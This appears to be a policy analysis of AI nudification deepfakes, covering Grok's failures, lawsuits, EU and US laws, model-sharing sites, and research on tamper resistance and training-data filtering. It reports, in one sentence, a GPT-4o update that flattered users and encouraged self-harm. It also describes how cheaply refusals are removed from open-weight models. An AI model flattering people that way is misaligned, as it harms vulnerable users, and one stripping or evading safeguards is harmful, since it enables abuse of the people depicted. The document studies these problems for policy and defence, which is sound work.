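| April | Grok's app | The Tech Transparency Project reported that the app refused to undress women in uploaded photos |

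The editing ban applied worldwide, so on paper it protected an Indonesian woman whose photo a user abroad wanted to alter. Only the limit on generating pictures from scratch depended on the user's location.

The fall from about half to below 10% may understate the improvement because it compares shares, not numbers. Suppose Grok made 53 pictures of people in minimal attire for every 47 others at New Year. If the number of other pictures stayed at 47, a 10% share would mean about five pictures in minimal attire, a 90% reduction. If the paywall also reduced the number of other pictures, the reduction would be larger.

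The paywall alone can't easily explain the change. Charging for a tool should reduce the number of pictures, but if paying users had asked for the same mixture as everyone else, about half would still have shown people in minimal attire. Either X's other safeguards had begun to work or the people still asking wanted different things. Both are plausible, since the craze was two weeks old and the publicity had turned hostile. AI Forensics concluded only that the figures suggested "some safeguards". It also took its measurement so close to the editing ban that the ban's effect can't be separated from the effect of changes X made without announcing them.

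Still, this is fairly good evidence for provider responsibility. X reduced the most visible abuse within days of trying, without any other company's help. No app store, school or government has shown an effect of that size on nudification. The quick reduction also means X could have prevented much of the harm by doing the same before it launched the editing tool in December.

The results for Grok's own website and app were much worse. AI Forensics found pictures there that were far more explicit than those on X, and on 19 January it was still finding synthetic media of people who appeared to be minors, which it reported to French regulators. X had promised changes to Grok's account on X, so it could keep that promise while the same company offered a less restricted tool elsewhere. Some users may have moved from X to that tool. Nobody outside the company can measure this displacement, because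 pictures made on the website and app are private unless users share them.

By April the app was refusing requests while abuse still got through in public replies, which seemed to reverse the earlier pattern, but the two results came from different kinds of requests. The Tech Transparency Project tried to remove women's clothes, while the most common request in the Delft data was for more revealing clothes. An app could refuse to undress women and still fulfill that request. The Delft cases also came from hundreds of real users, who are a much harder test than a few attempts by a watchdog. The April result shows that xAI had fixed the most obvious failure in the app, but it doesn't show how often a determined user would succeed.

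A later investigation, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), reported in June that Grok's platform still held explicit AI-made content despite the company's promises. Hosting old pictures is a different failure from making new ones. If the pictures dated from before the restrictions, xAI had neglected to remove them. Removing them should be easier than preventing abuse, because xAI can search pictures already on its servers without delaying anyone's request.

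None of these tests measured how many harmless edits Grok now refuses. X could have reduced the share of abusive pictures by blocking nearly every edit of a person, which would leave little of the feature. An audit that included both abusive requests and ordinary ones, such as changing a coat or a background, would show how accurate the safeguards are.

X also controls its social network, where accounts could still send people to dedicated nudification tools even if Grok were perfectly safe. In his article for AlgorithmWatch, Marsh describes accounts on X that advertise these tools, rank them, or hold competitions for credits to use them. Many have hundreds of followers and names that include terms such as "Nudify", which even a crude keyword filter would catch. AlgorithmWatch reported one post of this kind, and X replied that the post didn't break its rules.

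### ChatGPT and Gemini

Jones argues that most major AI developers designed their products so that people couldn't use them to make sexualised images. This slightly overstates the safeguards of Grok's competitors. ChatGPT refused such requests in Bloomberg's January test, but Ding and colleagues note that people have used both ChatGPT and Gemini for bikini edits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also notes that image generators from Google, OpenAI and others can be misused in the same way.

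These reports show that the abuse can happen, but not how often. Researchers can't sample private chats as they sampled Grok's replies, and OpenAI's published failure rates come from test prompts that the company chose. If one assistant refuses 99% of abusive requests and another refuses 90%, the second lets through ten times as many for the same number of attempts, yet a journalist who tried each a few times might well see both refuse every time. A useful comparison would give every assistant the same photographs of fictional people and the same several hundred requests, including some for swimwear and harmless edits. The Grok episode led to several tests of one company's product, but no comparison of this kind.

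European regulators may soon have more information about ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that on 31 August the EU added ChatGPT to the services with extra duties under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with duties to assess and reduce risks, including those from illegal content and those to users' wellbeing. The Act also lets researchers request public data, but this will help them less with ChatGPT than with X, because little of what ChatGPT produces is public.

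### Investigations and lawsuits

X acted under pressure from many governments at once. India ordered it to review Grok's technology and governance and deliver a report. French officials widened an existing investigation of X to include deepfakes, and Britain's online regulator opened an inquiry. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X's app. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* lists these responses and adds that the European Commission could fine X up to 6% of its annual revenue. The case drew this attention partly because X's own chatbot posted the pictures it made. Regulators had previously excused social networks for what their users posted.

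In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits under consumer protection law against several of Musk's companies, including X and xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Jones argues that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product" and then misled the public in January about what they had fixed. He points out that the standalone app and website still made sexualised pictures, and says the companies were slow to respond when users openly shared ways round Grok's limits. He also says the paywall didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

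The last criticism is only partly fair. A paywall probably deters casual users, who seem to have been a large share of those involved, and payment details make the rest easier to identify. But the company then earns money from anyone who stays to make abusive pictures, so a paywall is a poor substitute for refusing the request.

According to Rankin, both lawsuits draw heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about what Grok did. More could emerge if the courts make the companies hand over internal records, such as how many abusive requests Grok received and when executives learned of them. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 10,000 violations would cost $25 million, but it would have to prove the number at trial.

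The company replies that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to make such material should be prosecuted. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's suit against a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. It filed the suit while other plaintiffs were arguing that the company itself was responsible. Both the user and the company can be responsible, because a user can be guilty of a crime that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented. Suing one user also does little about a surge in which, according to the Delft evidence, most people involved may have made only one or two requests each.

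### Laws that ban a function

A law that bans named tools goes out of date for the same reasons as any other blocklist, so legislators have tried to describe the forbidden function instead. Their wording determines whether the law covers only dedicated apps or general assistants too.

The EU's wording is the most elaborate. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions, which took effect on 2 December. For a company that offers an AI system, the test for images of adults works roughly as follows.

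1. The system must be able to produce realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent.
2. If making such material is the system's intended purpose, the ban applies.
3. If it isn't, the ban applies only if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification.
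4. Even then, the company complies if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome, and corrects any misuse that it observes or that others report.

Because of the word "reproducible", one freak result doesn't put a provider in breach of the law. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider therefore has to show that its filter works, and the standard rises as other companies improve theirs. If ChatGPT and Gemini reliably refuse a request that Grok grants, that is evidence that Grok's safeguards are inadequate.

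The European Parliament and Council also explicitly reject a rule based on capability alone, stating that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. A rule against any software "capable of" nudification would cover most modern photo editors, however good their safeguards, and even Photoshop, since a patient user could use it for this purpose. A narrower rule against software "designed to" nudify would exclude general-purpose assistants.

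American state laws fall at several points between these positions. Only five of the 63 that Ding and colleagues reviewed explicitly target technology companies or developers, and only two of those, Tennessee's and Arkansas's, clearly put responsibility on those who make the tools. California's law requires social networks to let people report fake sexual images, and New York's lets victims seek court orders to make websites remove them, so both deal with images that already exist. The Texas law makes it an offence for an individual to create an intimate deepfake without consent, but exempts providers and developers of publicly accessible AI applications. Minnesota's law, passed in May 2026, is a later addition to the count.

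| Wording | Example | Dedicated nudification site | General assistant with weak safeguards | General assistant with good safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for the purpose | Tennessee | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Used to make a deepfake, without reasonable safeguards | Arkansas | Covered once someone has used it | Covered once someone has used it | Not covered |
| Allows a user to nudify a picture | Minnesota | Covered | Covered | Perhaps covered if a request gets through |
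| Intended for the purpose, or foreseeable without adequate safeguards | EU | Covered, unless it reliably establishes consent | Covered | Not covered |
| Capable of it | Hypothetical | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Ding and colleagues point out that a tool clearly built for nudification could break the law in Tennessee before anyone uses it, but not in Arkansas. The provider of a general assistant is probably safe from liability in Tennessee whatever users do with it, but in Arkansas it can be sued after the first deepfake if its safeguards were poor. The EU's wording applies from the start to tools intended for nudification, and to general tools as soon as the abuse is foreseeable.

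Prosecutors may also struggle to prove what an app was "designed for". Few developers of photo apps advertise nudification in their store listings, so a prosecutor may have only an innocent description and a general editing tool as evidence. Marketing can help the prosecutor. Jones says that xAI promoted a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, and a court might decide that the company had designed that mode for a forbidden purpose even if the assistant as a whole had many other uses. But a provider could avoid this risk by removing the label without changing the model.

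The Minnesota wording has the opposite difficulty. A service must not "allow" a user to nudify a picture, and the passage that Ding and colleagues quote contains no exception for reasonable safeguards. If courts read it strictly, a provider that blocked 999 of 1,000 attempts would still break the law. A cautious provider would therefore refuse all edits to people's clothing. But courts may decide that a company doesn't "allow" what it has seriously tried to prevent, and the law would then work much like the European one.

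In January the British government said it would outlaw nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, announces police guidance on the resulting offences, which are in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The title and the Home Office's term "nudification tools" suggest dedicated products more than general assistants. Whether a general assistant can count as an "intimate image generator" will depend on the definition in the Act and how courts apply it. A criminal offence may deter a British developer more than a fine would, but it will be difficult to enforce against an operator who lives abroad.

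### The bikini problem

The EU's test covers general assistants, but much of what people did with Grok in January would have passed it. The preamble defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts or nipples. It excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if those parts aren't visible, and mentions apps for trying on clothes. The ban therefore doesn't cover a picture of a classmate in an ordinary bikini, even if it humiliates her and she clearly objects.

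American law leaves a similar gap. The Take It Down Act forbids publishing "intimate" images. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* says that people typically interpret "intimate" as nude, and that the legal status of "undressed" pictures that don't show nudity is unsettled.

Legislators defined the ban narrowly because they needed a boundary that a company could apply to millions of pictures, and it is much easier to check whether a body part is visible than whether a picture is degrading. In the preamble, they justify the ban's limit on free expression partly by calling it "closely tailored". Under a wider ban, a provider would have to distinguish between a swimwear shop and a bully who make the same edit, which it usually can't do. But the narrow definition makes the law weakest on the type of picture that made Grok notorious.

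Other laws may partly fill the gap. Large numbers of bikini edits could count as a risk that large services must reduce under the Digital Services Act, even if no single picture is illegal. Consumer protection law depends on what a company has said. X promised to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing, so Virginia can accuse it of breaking that promise without proving that each picture was unlawful. But this works only against companies that make promises, and companies that follow the case might promise less.

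### Removing the pictures, and enforcing the bans

The Take It Down Act, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, gives X 48 hours to remove a reported intimate image that Grok posted in a reply. This duty doesn't stop Grok from making another, and it doesn't cover pictures that users keep in private chats, because those aren't on a public platform. It also works poorly in a surge. At the rate the New York Times estimated for early January, Grok would have posted about 400,000 sexualised pictures of women in 48 hours. Even if the Act had covered all of them, the victims would have had to find and report them.

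Britain now has a 48-hour limit too, but the EU has no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. The sites actively hosted fake images of eight members. For 22 members, "gateway" pages displayed a portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. A law that bans a function, such as generating these images, may not cover gateway pages because they generate nothing themselves, even though they present a potential victim alongside the tool. The researchers want the EU to extend its ban to these pages.

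EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real. But it says legislators rushed the ban through in a package meant to simplify the AI Act, when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of forbidden practices. It also objects that European companies can still export systems that are banned in the EU. A company could therefore stop selling nudification tools to Europeans and go on selling them to everyone else, including people who want to undress a European in a photo.

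It is too early to know how strictly authorities will apply the ban. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so companies had about four months to prepare. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Until it finalises them, providers can't be sure which safeguards will count as adequate.

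The fines are much more threatening to large providers than to small nudification sites. The maximum for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, Jarovsky explains, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A dedicated site with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, and only if the authorities can find its owner.

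## What downloadable models leave for a gatekeeper to control

Regulators can fine a provider, and a provider can change what its assistant refuses, but neither has much influence over a model file downloaded to someone's own computer. When the user requests a picture, that computer generates it and saves it to a folder.

When a downloaded model runs locally, no request leaves the machine, so domain blocks and network keyword filters have nothing to inspect. The company that trained the model also has no requests to inspect and no account to suspend. Only software on the computer itself could detect the program, and on a privately owned machine the owner decides whether to install that software.

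Developers can publish safety filters alongside an open-weight model, but users can easily switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Refusals trained into the model are only a little more durable, since fine-tuning or direct changes to the parameters can remove them at low cost. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that this used to take a senior data scientist, but anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it.

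Developers also can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b this way, because that model is open-weight and people download it more than three million times a month from the model library Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but the existing copies would keep working.

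Some people use open-weight models through an app, which may run the model on a rented server that the host can shut down. Control is hardest when the model and the photo are both on the user's own computer.

### How many altered models there are

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the best count of image models built to depict real people. The researchers collected public descriptions of models on Civitai, a site where people share image generators, and found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People downloaded these models almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were small add-on files that adjust a general image model so it can draw one particular person. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs and a good home computer.

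The label "celebrity" was used loosely. More than a thousand of the models had Instagram tags, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were meant for deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women.

It is harder to tell how many people wanted the models for sexual pictures. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use. The researchers didn't generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, and nobody can count the pictures people made after downloading the models.

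Researchers have also counted text models that no longer refuse harmful requests. These models matter for fraud and malware rather than for making fake nude images. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the study that also examined underground forums, found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 text models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, identified 8,608. The most recent count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates original models from the compressed copies that other people make so the models will run on ordinary computers.

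| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Text models with refusals removed, created up to early 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Text models with altered safeguards, 2025 | 8,608 |
| Michigan Public | Models altered by one popular technique, May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
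| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of those and similar models, same period | 8,164 |

The earlier counts probably include many copies, so the figure of 3,471 doesn't mean that the number of altered models has fallen since 2025. With copies included, 10a Labs' count is 11,635. By the same count, people published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool that automates the alteration began to spread, and about 338 a month afterwards.

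All these counts are approximate because 10a Labs searched mainly for keywords and had a language model sort the results, without checking the model's accuracy against human judgements. Still, the altered models do behave differently. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe requests on average, compared with 74.1% for the modified ones, according to 10a Labs' account of his results.

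10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that relied on or recommended altered text models, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. Developers began to publish more of these applications in mid-2025, before the new tool appeared. The rise coincided with the growth of a service that lets developers install a model with one command, so 10a Labs concludes that ease of installation mattered more than the number of models available.

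### Whether less skilled users still need a service

If running a model at home were as easy as opening a website, blocks on websites and apps would soon cover very little. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how close we are to that point. The study examined 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan discussion about making fake intimate images, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content. Both sets cover 165 days between June and November 2025.

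The 4chan and Reddit communities used quite different tools. On 4chan, people mostly discussed making pictures on their own computers. They mentioned add-on files 13,834 times and commercial nudification products only 284 times. Guides posted there led to 156 add-on files that targeted 141 female celebrities and no men. On Reddit, the researchers found links to 54 commercial apps. The nudification model that 4chan users mentioned most came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit.

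This suggests that many less skilled users still depend on services that somebody can block. It doesn't show what share of them do, because the researchers searched Reddit for the names of commercial apps and didn't similarly count people who ran models themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figure of more than 40 million monthly visitors to nudification websites is better evidence that demand for ready-made services remains large.

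Requests for pictures on 4chan also suggest a shortage of skill. The researchers found 17,702 posts asking someone else to make an image, and only 62 got a reply that supplied one. The true number is probably higher, since the software that labelled the posts missed some of these replies and people may have answered elsewhere. But even if the software missed nine out of ten, fewer than 4% of the requests succeeded. Most people who wanted a particular picture and couldn't make it had to learn how, find a commercial service or give up.

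Among the few 4chan users who posted under a name, 71 started in other roles and later began to post images they had made. Of these, 40 (56%) had previously exchanged messages with "educators", the researchers' term for people who share guides and answer technical questions. Medeiros and colleagues propose disrupting educators to stop newcomers from becoming producers. The idea is plausible, but they don't report how many people talked to an educator and never produced anything, so we can't tell from the 56% whether the teaching made a difference. More than 95% of the posts were also anonymous, and people who choose a name may be unusually committed.

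Even people in the 4chan community who knew how to avoid hosted services still used them when they were convenient. Grok accounted for about 13% of the community's mentions of AI models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, the best-known open-weight image generator. One guide explained how to train add-on files on rented computers. xAI can refuse requests to Grok, and a company that rents out computers can at least close an account when someone reports it.

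Reddit posts show both the value and the limits of acting against commercial services. One app dominated the discussion until October 2025, when its operator changed its terms to let it cancel the free credits users earned by recruiting others. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Elsewhere, users asked what had happened to a nudification bot that had stopped working, and someone replied with a referral link to another. About two-thirds of the posts that mentioned an app contained such a link. A less skilled user whose service closes may therefore be invited to another within hours, without having to learn anything about open-weight models.

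### Civitai and the model-sharing sites

Most people can't train a large image model from scratch, so even those who generate images on their own computers must first download one. The sites that host models can therefore control access to them, but only before the download. Civitai was the most important of these sites for deepfakes. It hosted 1,884 of the deepfake models in the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, compared with 197 on Hugging Face.

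Civitai prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", but it didn't clearly ban models that could produce such pictures, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with innocent sample images. Hugging Face had a stricter rule against content published without the consent of the people represented, but it seems to have enforced the rule largely in response to complaints.

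Civitai did act when it considered the matter serious enough. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. A host that checks uploads can apparently keep a category of model off its public pages.

Payment companies forced Civitai to go further in 2025. It first banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer use cards to buy the site's internal currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai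 Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the same month Civitai banned models designed to depict real people, citing payment companies and new laws.

Hawkins and colleagues calculated that all the "Celebrity" models together had earned about $1,500 in tips, so cutting off those tips would not have deterred many uploaders. The payment companies had influence because the site needed card payments to run its business, and it gave up a category of models that earned its creators almost nothing. The site still survived, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Civitai as a platform that turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies withdrew.

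Before the ban, Civitai had hosted more than 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media. Its article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. About a tenth of the collection reappeared on that site alone. People probably re-uploaded the models they valued most, and others circulated through file-sharing services that no one has fully searched, so the ban did not necessarily eliminate the other nine-tenths.

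On 4chan, mentions of models, add-on files and similar resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the ban may have displaced sharing from Civitai to the forum, but their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with earlier activity. The posts themselves are better evidence than the number of mentions. One user complained that people now had to make private replacements, and that he couldn't find models of two particular celebrities. At least for him, the ban made the models harder to get, though he still looked for them.

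A sharing ban protects celebrities much more than private individuals. An actress may have dozens of strangers making models of her, and most of the people who use those models would not make their own. If hosts remove the public files, those users have to find a private copy or learn to train a model. But someone who wants pictures of a classmate or colleague can supply the photographs himself and has no reason to upload the result. One 4chan user said he had made add-on files of every girl he knew, which no host would have had the chance to remove.

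Taking down altered text models is a different problem because each one may exist in several places. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original and concluded that removing the original "does not meaningfully reduce availability". But one producer's 192 originals accounted for about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged about two. Removing a popular model's original page would therefore do very little to limit access, but many obscure models may have no copies at all.

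Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, whereas more than a thousand accounts produced originals. 10a Labs therefore calls the accounts that redistribute models the narrowest point in the supply. Closing the three would remove thousands of files at once but wouldn't necessarily halve use, because others could take over their work, which is largely automated and partly a response to user requests. One of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says those models persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many, so the effect of the account's disappearance isn't yet known.

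Hosts could make re-uploading harder by sharing lists of the files they remove, much as Meta shared web addresses with other companies. Exact matching would catch a renamed file but miss one that someone had compressed or trained further. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can indicate whether two models share an ancestor. These tests might help with altered copies, but shared ancestry alone wouldn't justify removing a model, because a harmless model for drawing landscapes and a deepfake model may both descend from Stable Diffusion.

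### Safeguards trained into the model

If hosts can't control what happens after a download, developers could try to build models that resist harmful changes. Researchers call this tamper resistance, which usually means training a model so that its refusals survive further training by someone else.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight text models, five of them versions with extra defences. For each pairing of model and tampering, they tried about 40 settings, as a persistent attacker might. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. To exclude models that agreed to everything but had become useless, they counted only results in which the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more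 than a tenth.

Every model failed, including those with extra defences, and the worst result for each was above 0.74. The most successful of the five defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also made the model much worse at general tasks. Before anyone had tampered with it, the defended model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Most of the models were small, with up to eight billion parameters, but two larger ones did no better in a shorter test, and one with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93.

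Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. A few helped against a much weaker attack that used little training and only 2% harmful examples. In the best case, a carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might be worth having because a business can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data, but it is unlikely to stop someone who wants to remove them.

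These results also explain why developers' claims have been too optimistic. Casper and colleagues report that researchers proposing a defence often say it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training (each step is one small adjustment to the model). When other researchers test the defences, the best survive only several hundred steps. Casper also co-wrote *TamperBench*, so the two papers aren't independent, but *TamperBench* tests the claim directly.

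### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge at all, rather than train it to withhold that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same kind of general text, one with the complete data and others with the risky material filtered out.

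The filter began with a keyword blocklist. The simple version deleted any document that contained at least two listed terms. A more precise version passed those documents to a classifier, which decided whether the text was really about the dangerous subject. The list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, it removed 9.36% alone and 4.96% with the classifier. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

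A word list works better on training documents than on people's requests to Grok. Scientists who wrote about viruses years ago weren't trying to avoid a filter, so their vocabulary is stable. A false alarm also does less harm, because it removes one document from an enormous collection instead of refusing someone's request. O'Brien and colleagues could delete more than necessary, and they saw no loss of ability on tests of unrelated subjects.

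The researchers trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the missing subject, in as many as 10,000 steps. The models still did poorly on questions about it, and they withstood more than ten times as much training as models with earlier defences. This is the strongest result for any safeguard built into an open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge its limits.

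A filtered model can still use information it is given. The filtered models did well in an "open-book" test, where the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding another defence that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous subjects helped, but no combination resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The tests also used fairly weak models and asked multiple-choice and similar questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful processors.

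O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main obstacle may be data rather than computing power. The biology texts and questions they used come from a collection that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. The whole collection cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material may be much harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering works best when the missing knowledge is rare and takes an expert to replace.

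Filtering training data looks less promising as a way to prevent nudification. Nude pictures are neither rare nor technical, and an add-on file for a particular person needs only a few dozen photographs. A developer could make the original model worse at producing nudity by removing all of it from the training data, but someone else could restore that ability by training the model on pictures from the internet. No one has run the equivalent of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on an image model large enough to settle whether filtering would work, and the biology result shouldn't be taken as evidence that it would.

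Filtering training data also changes what a model knows more than how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues examined language models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text, and found that the filtering didn't consistently make them harder to corrupt. Their explanation is that toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests require no precise facts. Cheating on an essay is an even clearer case, because any training data that teaches a model to write well also teaches it to write someone's homework.

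The biology result may not carry over to every large model either. Casper and colleagues mention that one attempt at filtering made no difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. They can't say exactly why, because developers seldom publish how much data they filtered or how.

### Testing a model before release

A release is permanent, so a developer's last chance to act is before release. The developer can fine-tune the model to be as harmful as possible, as an attacker might, and measure what the altered version can do. Testing only the ordinary version isn't enough, because its refusals may hide abilities that anyone could later expose.

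Few developers report testing their models with harmful fine-tuning before release. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer published results from such tests. There is no standard method, so a developer could choose weak attacks and get a reassuring result. *TamperBench* might help because it gives everyone the same attacks, but it covers text models, not the image generators used for nudification.

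Developers can also release a model in stages. They might first offer it through their own servers, watch how people misuse it and publish the parameters later. This gives them the advantages of a hosted service for a few months, including the ability to withdraw the model. Staged release works only if developers are willing to delay or cancel the full release when they find a serious problem, and they learn little from it about misuse that requires retraining the model.

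The worst-case test would probably reveal a harmful capability in almost every image generator, because a model that can draw realistic people can presumably learn to draw them naked. A developer would then have to decide whether that is reason enough to keep the model closed when similar ones are already available. The test is more informative for rare dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where a new model may be able to do something that existing ones can't.

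### What restricting open weights would cost

Casper and colleagues write mostly about risks, but they also say that open-weight models widen access to research and spread power beyond a few companies. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, for example, outside researchers could directly study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art system. Much of the evidence in this area depends on such access. Hossain and colleagues could not have run their tests with access only through a company's servers.

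Even models without refusals have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a researcher at a US government-supported counterterrorism centre told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate attacks. The developer of one tool for removing refusals objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what everyone's AI may say. He believes that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would entrench their power. He is also preparing to keep his tool available if hosts remove the models made with it.

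That argument has some force for text models, where a refusal may block a novelist or a security researcher as well as a criminal. It has very little for a file that only produces pictures of one woman who never agreed to it, because removing that file takes no general capability away from anyone. Some files that depict a real person would be used for satire or with that person's permission, but a host could ask the uploader for evidence of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

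Restricting the underlying image models would block far more uses unrelated to deepfakes. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 13.6% of the variants were for deepfakes, so banning every variant would have removed about six others for each deepfake model. Some of those others were also sexual, but most had other uses. Artists, advertisers and animators who never publish a variant also use the base models.

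A ban in one country would also leave plenty of models available elsewhere. According to 10a Labs, Chinese companies' models were the basis for 1% of new repositories in its count in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share then stayed close to half. People who remove refusals seem to use whichever good models are available, and 10a Labs doubts that they prefer Chinese models in particular. If American and European companies stopped publishing theirs, many of these people would probably switch to the models that remained. Researchers and small businesses in the countries that imposed the ban would also have to switch or do without.
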